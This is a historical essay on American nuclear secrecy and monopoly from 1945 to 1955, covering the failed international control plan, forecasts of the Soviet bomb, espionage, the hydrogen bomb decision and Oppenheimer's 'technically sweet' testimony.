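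Oppenheimer recalled that the people who thought about control in 1945 mostly knew they were asking for a reversal of Soviet policy. They hoped that atomic energy might bring one about, because it was a new field with international traditions and few established national controls. Even then, he wrote, they had to ask whether Soviet policy had already hardened into almost total refusal. They also had to consider that the United States, Britain and Canada had developed the bomb without their Soviet ally and announced it only when it was finished, which might make Moscow doubt their willingness to cooperate later.

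Oppenheimer thought these doubts called for early talks between heads of state. Instead, the American government concentrated on working out its own position, then took the matter to the United Nations, where delegates could deal only clumsily with the highest questions of policy. In its other dealings with the Soviet Union, the United States did not show the trust it was asking for on atomic energy. Atomic power would take many years to develop, so its promise meant little to people who were hungry and homeless after the war.

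Oppenheimer acknowledged that Americans would give up their military advantage only reluctantly, and that they longed for a world that would gladly let them be "the sole possessors of atomic weapons". He said these wishes were in "bleak contradiction" to a plan for giving up sovereignty, secrecy and rivalry. But he did not claim that a more generous approach would have worked. He wrote that the course of events gave little support to that view, and that only a historian with free access to Soviet decisions could begin to settle the question.

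Oppenheimer considered a simpler ban with modest inspection and again rejected it. It might have been worth trying before hostility deepened, but by 1948 he expected it to increase suspicion and deprive the United States of whatever advantage it had. He saw no proposal that offered hope in the short term.

### Why the plan failed

Later evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused almost any plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. This is one official's recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American. But the Soviet government did continue its bomb project throughout the talks, which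 is consistent with Gromyko's account.

One can also argue that no rival could have been expected to accept the American terms. According to Hatz, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organization RAND concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Wallace made a similar point in 1946, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its progress and of its uranium resources, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

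The original plan already had this problem, and Baruch made it worse. Under the original plan, the authority would first survey and control raw materials, and the United States could keep making bombs until a later stage that negotiators would have to set. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that their country would still be in a favorable position if the plan collapsed partway, which was a good reason for Washington to accept the plan but also for Moscow to reject it.

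The evidence that secrecy did harm is strongest for decisions inside the American government. Groves controlled much of the information and usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Few people could challenge him, because most knew less than he did and security rules kept better-informed critics quiet. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to bargain it away. In February 1946, news of Soviet spies set off a panic about losing "the atomic secret" and reduced public support for control. It is harder to show that secrecy changed the Soviet answer. Soviet spies had already reported on the project during the war, so American silence did not hide the bomb from Stalin, though it may well have confirmed to him that his allies did not trust him.

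These explanations are compatible. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think clearer, better-informed policy probably would not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Stalin's commitment to a bomb seems the most important cause, since it would have defeated a fairer plan too. American terms and secrecy made the Soviet refusal easier to justify.

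### What follows for the monopoly claim

The consultants assumed that the American monopoly would end, and neither their plan nor the failure of the talks proves that it had to. The Soviet refusal does support one of their reasons, that a capable rival would want its own bomb very badly. The talks could not show whether the Soviet Union was able to make one or how long that would take, which became clear only when it tested a bomb in August 1949.

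The talks also do not show that common ownership is unworkable, because nobody set up the authority. They do suggest that a monopoly is hard to trade away while it lasts. The owner wants to keep its advantage until it feels safe, and the rival does not want to open its territory while it has no weapon. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, Oppenheimer's plan came when the two governments were least able to agree, even though the United States had the most to offer then.

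## The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Oppenheimer had said that the American monopoly would end, but he had not expected it to end so soon. Neither had most of the officials, generals and scientists who had tried to predict when it would.

### Forecasts of how long the monopoly would last

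Oppenheimer told the Los Alamos scientists in November 1945 that bombs "will be universal if people wish to make them universal", but he did not say when. He based the forecast on the bombs being not too hard to make and not a real drain on the economy of any strong nation, and he expected both facts to become known. These facts help in judging whether a country could build a bomb, but they are little help in judging how quickly.

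Five months earlier, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, had been more specific in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They thought other countries might need three or four years after the first demonstration of a bomb to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to catch up fully if the United States kept working hard. They noted that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever the United States concealed. They also doubted that the United States could corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was likely to have large deposits somewhere.

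Most other forecasts predicted that the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb. The historian Michael Gordin collects many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces those of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its immediate predecessor.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration |
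| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| US central intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
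| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

These people were not all forecasting the same thing. Vandenberg wrote about working out "this atom science", which is an earlier step than testing a bomb. Gordin notes that most forecasters did not specify whether they meant the basic design, a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 could still say it in 1949, because they counted from the present each time.

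Groves revised his estimate within a few weeks. In September 1945 he thought the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if it made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. By November he had reached the figure in the table. In December he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren", according to a contemporary paper in a document collection hosted by the advocacy group ICAAD.

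His confidence came partly from the industrialists who had built the wartime plants. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, one of them, Rafferty, thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a plant that separated uranium by passing gas through porous barriers, and five years just to develop the barrier, unless it had knowledge that only the Americans possessed. In June 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would have needed a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. Estimates based on a barrier plant were a poor guide to when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, because its first one used plutonium and did not require such a plant.

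President Truman reportedly went further than Groves. According to Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023), he asked Oppenheimer on October 25, 1945, when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman replied, "Never." Nobody recorded the conversation, and stories about this meeting changed a good deal in the retelling, so the exact word is uncertain. But it fits what Truman said elsewhere. At a press conference on October 8 (Truman Library, 1945), he said that the science behind the bomb was already known worldwide and that only the know-how was secret. Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS* reported with some astonishment that in 1953, after leaving office, he told an interviewer he was "not convinced" the Russians had this know-how, even though he had announced their first test himself.

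### What the government published and what it kept secret

After Hiroshima, the United States could not hide the fact that an atomic bomb works. Franck and colleagues had foreseen the value of this knowledge. They wrote that if a race was inevitable, the country would do better to delay showing the bomb, so that others would join reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork". Stalin knew that a bomb would work if his engineers could repeat what the Americans had done, whereas Roosevelt's officials had needed to decide whether to pay for something that might fail.

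The government also deliberately published a lot of information. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led its wartime science, told the secretary of war that the government would have to release selected information because a free country could not keep the secret for long (*The Manhattan Project*). On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics, described the reactors and the methods of separating uranium, and gave the plants' locations. It left out the implosion design and the plants' engineering details.

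A rival could learn from it which methods had worked, and so avoid some expensive trial and error, but not how to make a barrier or keep a large reactor running.

Congress then made the secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, created the Atomic Energy Commission and a legal category called "restricted data". This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless the Commission released the data. Information in these fields was therefore secret from the start, even if no official had classified it. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. The act also cut off most exchanges with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb and already knew much of what the act protected.

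One of Groves's more important secrets was that an Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. According to Gordin, very few people knew this, and the uranium shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help process uranium.

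### How the Soviet Union built its bomb

Soviet physicists under Igor Kurchatov began working out the physics of a bomb in the middle of the war. The project was small until August 1945, when Stalin ordered an all-out effort and put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge. Kurchatov and Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had a timetable of two and a half years.

The Soviet Union already knew a great deal about the American bomb when the Atomic Energy Act became law in 1946, so the Act came too late to protect the design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had come to Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists. In June 1945, weeks before the first test and more than a year before the Act, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed information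 from Los Alamos.

Uranium was much harder to get. Steury writes that American ore was often at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union had to use ore with as little as one or two percent. The Soviets needed outside supplies quickly. In 1945 a Soviet team searching occupied Germany found more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide, and Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that this had saved about a year. More ore came from the mines near Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia, and by 1946 the Soviet Union was also working deposits in the Urals.

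German specialists helped to process the uranium. Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked for the company that made uranium metal for the Nazi government, set up production with his team at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Other Germans worked on separating isotopes at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Riehl's metal probably contributed more to it. The Germans' useful skills were in chemistry and metal production. The German project had never had a working reactor, so Steury overstates what German expertise could offer in saying that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

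Groves had correctly identified the obstacles to a Soviet bomb, which were the uranium shortage, ruined heavy industry and the needs of a poor civilian population. Gordin argues that he and the other forecasters missed Stalin's ability to override those needs by force. Stalin took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe, had prospectors search Central Asia for uranium and used prisoners to build the new plants. A normal government with the same economy could hardly have done this without unrest, so Groves's figures might have been reasonable for a different kind of state.

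Problems with the reactor that produced the plutonium delayed the first Soviet test by eighteen months, according to a history excerpted on the site Weapons and Warfare. The bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

### How much time espionage saved

In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy, which had no access to Soviet records, concluded that spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway, who had much better evidence, judged in his 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That would mean spying saved the Soviets two or three years.

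Fuchs delivered the design four years before the test, but its value was limited because the Soviet Union still lacked fissile material. In the summer of 1945 it had no reactor to make plutonium and too little uranium to fuel one. Its scientists had to find the ore, turn it into very pure metal, build the reactor and then extract the plutonium chemically. Documents could only help them avoid some mistakes at each stage.

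Getting a design years early was therefore worth less than it seems. If Soviet physicists could have finished their own before the plutonium was ready, Fuchs's description would have saved no time on the design. They were certainly capable of designing a bomb eventually, since in September 1951 they tested an improved one of their own with a yield of 38 kilotons of TNT, nearly twice that of the Nagasaki bomb. But it is doubtful that they could have had a reliable design by August 1949, especially as Stalin wanted no failures and a proven model reduced that risk.

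Spying also helped with production, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. In 1943, spies' reports on plutonium pointed Soviet scientists to a route to a bomb that avoided separating uranium isotopes. Both estimates include this benefit as well as the help with design.

The Soviet Union had something close to a blueprint of the bomb itself, though not of every plant, and it built the bomb in four years instead of the ten Groves had predicted. He was right that documents were not enough, but he overestimated how long the remaining work would take.

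### Why the test came as a surprise

American intelligence had good evidence of Soviet progress and misread it. From late 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making distilled calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium that pure was making uranium metal. CIA analysts calculated that the shipments might be enough to make 60 tons of the metal a month, and judged that the Soviet Union appeared to be building two plutonium reactors.

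The analysts then set this evidence aside because they trusted prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for such a program. In June 1947 they supposed that it had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. They reasoned that if it now moved as fast as the Manhattan Project had, it could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest.

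The Soviet program took almost exactly as long as the American one to get from its first reactor to its first bomb. Kurchatov's first reactor started on December 25, 1946, and the test followed two years and eight months later. Steury nevertheless concludes that the American experience was not a valid timeline for the Soviet program. The analysts set their starting point about six months too late, but their bigger mistake was to treat the American pace as a worst case and expect the Soviet Union to be much slower.

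Later clues did not change American analysts' minds. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which kept mid-1953 as the most probable date, cited information that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. A July 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, mentions signs that the Soviet Union had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. It suggests that analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the plant had nothing to extract yet. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on August 24, five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, they did so again on September 20, after the test but three days before Truman announced it.

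Oppenheimer also misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In a letter of April 1948 he wrote that he tended to believe it would not have one "for a long time to come". When the letter was read aloud at his 1954 hearing, he said, "This was a bad guess." In his testimony of April 13 he said he had not expected the Soviet test so soon and called it "an immense shock". The test also set off the debate over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Since 1947 he had been emphasizing how slowly any country would accumulate fissile material, which may be why he guessed so badly. Accumulation was indeed slow, but the Soviet Union had started earlier and pushed harder than he knew.

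Secrecy made such mistakes more likely. Gordin finds that people with more access to classified information tended to expect the Soviet bomb to take longer. Groves gave great weight to the uranium monopoly, and most outsiders could not question its value because they had never heard of it. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for Soviet spies. Intelligence agencies could not freely pool what they knew, and the armed services leaned toward dates that suited them. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, and the Navy expected it later. This partly supports Oppenheimer's view that secrecy harms the country that practices it, although here it harmed American planning and not the bomb project.

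Soviet secrecy is evidence against Oppenheimer's view that secrecy fails. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, and from 1948 CIA officers complained that no useful scientific information was coming out. The Soviet government hid how close it was to a bomb until after the test, though it did so by imposing hardship on its own people that a democracy would not accept.

### What determined the date

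If no spy, including Fuchs, had passed on American secrets, Holloway's estimate implies that the monopoly would have lasted six or seven years instead of four. The extra two or three years would have mattered a great deal to a government planning for war, but the monopoly would still have ended. Gaining that time would have required keeping the secret from every spy in a project that employed half a million people. The case therefore supports the first part of the secrecy claim, that withholding knowledge delays a capable rival only briefly.

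Anglo-American control of uranium probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than secrecy did. No one can say exactly by how many months, but if a hundred tons of captured uranium oxide saved the Soviet Union a year, the shortage must have been severe. It held up the work even though the Soviets already had the design. That control could not last either, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once countries had a reason to look for it.

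The Soviet bomb strongly confirms the claim that monopoly fails, but only within limits. The Soviet Union had good physicists, a large territory, a desperate wish to catch up and a ruler who could ignore the cost. Its success does not show what a poorer or less determined country would have done. The United States also kept its lead after losing the monopoly. In 1949 it had well over a hundred bombs, while the Soviet Union had just detonated its first, and Soviet numbers did not catch up until the 1970s. Franck and colleagues were almost exactly right about when the first rival bomb would appear, but their estimate of eight to ten years for a rival to draw level was far too short.

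## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 turned the hydrogen bomb from a minor American research project into an urgent policy question. Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee advised against building it that October, but President Truman overruled the committee three months later. Oppenheimer was trying to explain this advice at the 1954 hearing when he made his often-quoted remark about doing whatever is "technically sweet".

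### Changes of mind before 1949

In their history of the hydrogen bomb debate, *In Any Light*, Galison and Bernstein (1989) show that most of the leading physicists changed sides at least once. Late in the war, Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended postwar work on the hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super". After Hiroshima they turned against it. In September 1945 a panel of four (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) advised the government not to develop it. Compton wrote that they would rather lose a war than win one through the human disaster such a weapon would cause.

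Edward Teller disagreed. On October 31, 1945, he wrote to Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years. Galison and Bernstein use this passage as the epigraph to their article. Teller's statement is closer to the strong feasibility claim than anything Oppenheimer said about the weapon, and he meant it as a reason to go ahead. He thought international control would be more stable if people knew how bad the weapons could get.

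In 1947, with the talks on international control making no progress, Fermi and then Oppenheimer supported slow research on the Super. The work went very slowly; by Teller's count, he and two other senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

### The committee's advice

The Soviet test ended this calm. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort on the scale of the wartime project. Lawrence and Teller lobbied for the bomb in Washington and at Los Alamos. On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the committee, that opposing research on the weapon would be folly. "We have always known it had to be done," he wrote, though he feared that the country would come to see the bomb as the way to keep the peace. Nine days later he signed a recommendation never to build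 it. Conant had said the bomb would go ahead "over my dead body", and Oppenheimer later credited much of his own change of position to him.

The committee met on October 29 and 30, with eight of its nine members present. The Commission asked whether to concentrate on more and better fission bombs or to pursue the Super, which would compete with them for reactor neutrons. It also asked whether the United States would ever use a Super, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs.

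The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to produce more fissile material and trying harder to make atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also backed the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its power. But no member would endorse a high-priority program for the Super. All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, were reluctant to see the United States take the lead in developing it, and thought it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort then.

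Some of their reasons were technical. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it, and many tests might be necessary. They also doubted that the Super would be cheaper than fission bombs for the area it destroyed. Lee DuBridge, a committee member and president of the California Institute of Technology, compared the costs in December. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs would do the same job as one Super on any realistic target. He estimated that each Super would use the fissile material of four fission bombs, plus reactor time that could have made material for four more. Allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

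The committee gave more weight to what the bomb would do to people. Its power would be limited only by the difficulty of delivering it, because its fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, was cheap and designers could always add more. Few military targets were large enough to need such a bomb, so the committee thought that using it would mean exterminating civilians.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them (Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley) signed a majority annex, which they used to argue that "a super bomb should never be produced". In the next sentence, however, they left some room for a later decision by writing that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". They also argued that American restraint could set an example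 by putting some limit on war, and that the United States could reply to a Soviet attack with the weapon just as effectively by using atomic bombs.

Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. They used harsher language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their renunciation was conditional. They wanted the President to tell the world that starting such a program was wrong, and to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test even without inspectors, which made their plan much easier to enforce than the 1946 plan for international control. The pledge could not stop secret research, but it might have prevented anyone from proving that a design worked.

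Galison and Bernstein point out weaknesses in both annexes. Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviet Union developed one, but also wrote that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Nobody on the committee explained why members who had accepted slow research since 1947 now wanted to renounce the weapon.

### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the bomb. Its members described a weapon that could obliterate a hundred or more square miles in a memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, and admitted that they could not settle the question themselves.

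Most of the pressure on Truman was to build the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked what moral difference there could be between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, listened to Oppenheimer and asked afterward how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

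Truman asked Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the bomb but reluctantly joined the other two in recommending that work proceed at least as far as a test. On January 31, 1950, Truman accepted the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. On March 10, after news of Klaus Fuchs's spying had increased the alarm, he secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work.

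### Why the 1951 idea changed opinion

The original design depended on heating deuterium to the hundreds of millions of degrees it needed to fuse, but the fuel tended to lose heat before the reaction could sustain itself. Adding tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would make ignition easier. However, tritium had to be made in reactors, using neutrons that could have made plutonium.

In 1950 the prospects for a hydrogen bomb got worse. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the reaction in deuterium would die out, and estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. In November the Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or a hundred and fifty ordinary atomic bombs.

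Early in 1951 Ulam took a new idea to Teller, who combined it with his own work. In a secret report dated March 9 they proposed using the exploding fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel to high density. Earlier designs had relied on the fission bomb mainly for heat. Teller realized that the bomb's radiation could compress the fuel. On paper, the hydrogen bomb was now practical and fairly cheap. In June Oppenheimer hosted a meeting in Princeton to assess the program, and Teller later said that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the new approach.

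Scientists then argued about whether the idea could have come sooner. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, called it a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned. He said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that adding more people before then would not have produced more progress. Teller presented the idea as a natural result of earlier work, which implied that a larger effort would have found it years before. Both men had a stake in the answer, since Bethe was defending Oppenheimer against the charge of delaying the bomb and Teller had complained for years that the program was too slow.

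Oppenheimer's view was closer to Bethe's. He told the hearing that the United States might have had a hydrogen bomb by 1947 or 1948, given good ideas in 1945 and the wish to use them. He thought it would still not have had one in 1954 without the ideas of 1951.

### The testimony of April 13, 1954

In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Oppenheimer insisted, under questioning by his own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, that the committee had not based its 1949 advice on the bomb's being impossible. "We did not like the weapon," he said, "not that it couldn't be made."

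He then said that nobody could know whether the committee would have taken the same view with the technical knowledge that came later. Its members had tried to weigh together how good the weapon was, what the enemy would probably do, and how far the step was inevitable anyway. They had thought the United States would be better off avoiding a hydrogen bomb race, even one it could win, because Americans were far more vulnerable to such weapons and far less likely to use them first. They had also expected Soviet scientists to imitate American work, so they did not want to set the pace.

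By 1954 he had become more doubtful about that last point. He thought it had probably been "wholly beyond our power to prevent the Russians somehow from getting ahead". But he had not changed his mind about the weapon. He said the world would be somewhat safer if both countries could have avoided it, though not entirely safe, since "atomic bombs are not jolly either".

Oppenheimer said "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" while explaining why the advisory committee would have written a different report about a better design. He added that people argue about what to do with such a thing only after they have had their technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He found it hard to imagine that the report would have had the same tone if the committee's members had known in late 1949 what they knew by early 1951.

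Oppenheimer returned to the subject on April 16, when he called the 1951 program "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said the 1949 program had made doubtful technical sense, so people could also argue that they did not want the bomb even if they could have it. With the new design, he said, only the military, political and humane questions remained.

Oppenheimer fared badly under cross-examination. In extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had opposed a high-priority commitment to build the bomb regardless of what further study showed. Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, reminded him of the words "should never be produced" and asked whether that meant opposing only a crash program. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program." He maintained that the committee had told the Commission its opposition was not permanent, which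 fits the qualification in the majority annex.

Robb also asked about Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had missed the 1949 meeting. Oppenheimer testified that he had not known Seaborg's opinion beforehand. Robb then produced a letter to Oppenheimer, dated two weeks before the meeting, in which Seaborg deplored the prospect of a great effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make that effort. Oppenheimer admitted that his testimony had not been true. He may have forgotten the letter, but the exchange is a reason to check his account of the committee against documents from 1949.

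### A law, a confession or a defense

The history of the hydrogen bomb contradicts the common reading of "technically sweet" as a law that scientists and governments will build whatever works elegantly. Truman approved the project in January 1950 and preparations for production in March, when the only design was a poor one that would soon look worse. The elegant idea came a year later. It made the bomb possible sooner than anyone had expected, but it cannot explain why the government had already decided to pay for it.

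Galison and Bernstein distinguish several arguments for a "technological imperative". Teller sometimes argued that nobody can stop science from following its course. He also thought scientists owed their country whatever knowledge they could find and should leave elected officials to decide how to use it. Other supporters argued that one of two hostile powers would build any feasible weapon, so the United States had to build it first. This last argument fits Truman's decision best. It is the weak form of the feasibility claim, because it relies mainly on rivalry to explain why feasible weapons get built.

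Oppenheimer did not treat his sentence as a law either. According to it, the argument over what to do should wait until after the technical success. But in 1952, a year after the new idea, he served with Vannevar Bush on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first full hydrogen test and to bar all such tests. The panel hoped that an agreement with the Soviet Union might still be possible while neither side had proved the weapon.

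Oppenheimer's explanation is more convincing as a confession about scientists. Several opponents of the bomb, including Bethe and Rabi, ended up working on it, at least part time, and open opposition among the scientists who knew the secret largely disappeared after the new design. But the design's elegance was not their only reason. Fermi had begun to help after Truman's decision, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, had already weakened resistance. Bethe testified that he started work that summer mainly in the hope of proving the bomb impossible. He was thinking more about the Soviet Union than about the elegance of the physics. He thought he might have taken a different view in 1949 if the 1951 idea had existed then, because once such weapons were possible, the United States should have them first.

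The sentence was also part of Oppenheimer's defense against accusers who said that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and then obstructed it after the President's decision. He could answer both charges if a bad design had made the 1949 advice reasonable and a good one had later changed his mind. The hearing gave any adviser a motive to slant his account. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in June 1954 the council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared such treatment might offer advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

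Self-defense cannot fully explain the sentence, though. If Oppenheimer had only wanted to protect himself, he could have attributed the committee's opposition to the design alone. Instead he told the board that the committee had disliked the weapon itself, and he repeated that the world would be safer without it. The sentence is probably an honest account of how technical success weakened an argument that he and his colleagues had been making on other grounds, though he told it in a way that also helped his case. It explains how people who had objected to a weapon can become willing to build it. Others, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, have since used it to explain their own work.

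### How long the American lead lasted

The United States tested its first hydrogen device on November 1, 1952. It was the size of a house, too big to use as a weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that used some fusion fuel but got most of its energy from fission, and did not use the Teller–Ulam idea. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers had predicted, and its fallout sickened Japanese fishermen, one of whom died. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

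The American lead was twenty months if measured between the two countries' first hydrogen bombs that a plane could carry, and three years if measured between their first tests of the principle. Counting only to the 1953 Soviet bomb gives nine months, which is too short because that bomb was a different and weaker kind of weapon. By any of these measures, the United States held its monopoly for less time than it had with the fission bomb.

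| Country | First fission test | First true hydrogen test | Time between the two | Time behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 7 months |
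| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 9 months |

The monopoly claim passes this test easily, since a determined rival caught up within three years. But we can infer little from that about other countries. China and France built hydrogen bombs long after the Soviet Union did, mostly because they had started on fission bombs later.

It is hard to say whether American restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He later cited the twenty-month gap to argue that the United States might have missed a chance to head off the race. The United States could still have defended itself while it waited. Two weeks after the 1952 hydrogen test, it exploded a pure fission bomb about forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

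The Soviet evidence gives less reason to think American restraint would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, started work on it in 1948, before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Oppenheimer's own doubts in 1954 support this view. A mutual test ban might still have worked where restraint by example would not, but no one offered Stalin one, so we don't know how he would have responded.

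### Independent discovery

Soviet scientists seem to have found the decisive idea themselves. Fuchs, in custody in Britain from early 1950, could not have told them about a discovery made in 1951. Sakharov recalled that several of his colleagues reached it at about the same time, in 1954. Some American writers have suspected that Soviet scientists learned about compression from the debris of the 1952 test, but Soviet participants denied it. Sakharov wrote that he and a colleague collected fresh snow in the hope of finding such debris, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

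Britain also had to do most of the work without American help, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut off its access to American weapon information. The United States resumed sharing that information in 1958, after Britain's successful tests. China had lost Soviet assistance by 1960 and still went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country.

These cases support Teller's belief that a competent team could find the idea, but they do not show that Bethe was wrong about 1951. Teller and Ulam had been working on something that the best calculations suggested might fail, while every later team knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The American test revealed this very valuable fact without anyone leaking the design.

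France is the country that secrecy most plausibly delayed. According to French participants, its scientists spent years on unpromising designs and settled on the right one only in 1967, when a British official reportedly confirmed that they were on the right track. But France's plant for highly enriched uranium did not reach full production until that year either, so secrecy may not have been the main cause of the delay.

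### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on the general principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with no security clearance, had pieced the principle together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine planned to print his article to show how little official secrecy protected. The government argued that the article contained "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act, even though a private citizen had worked it out.

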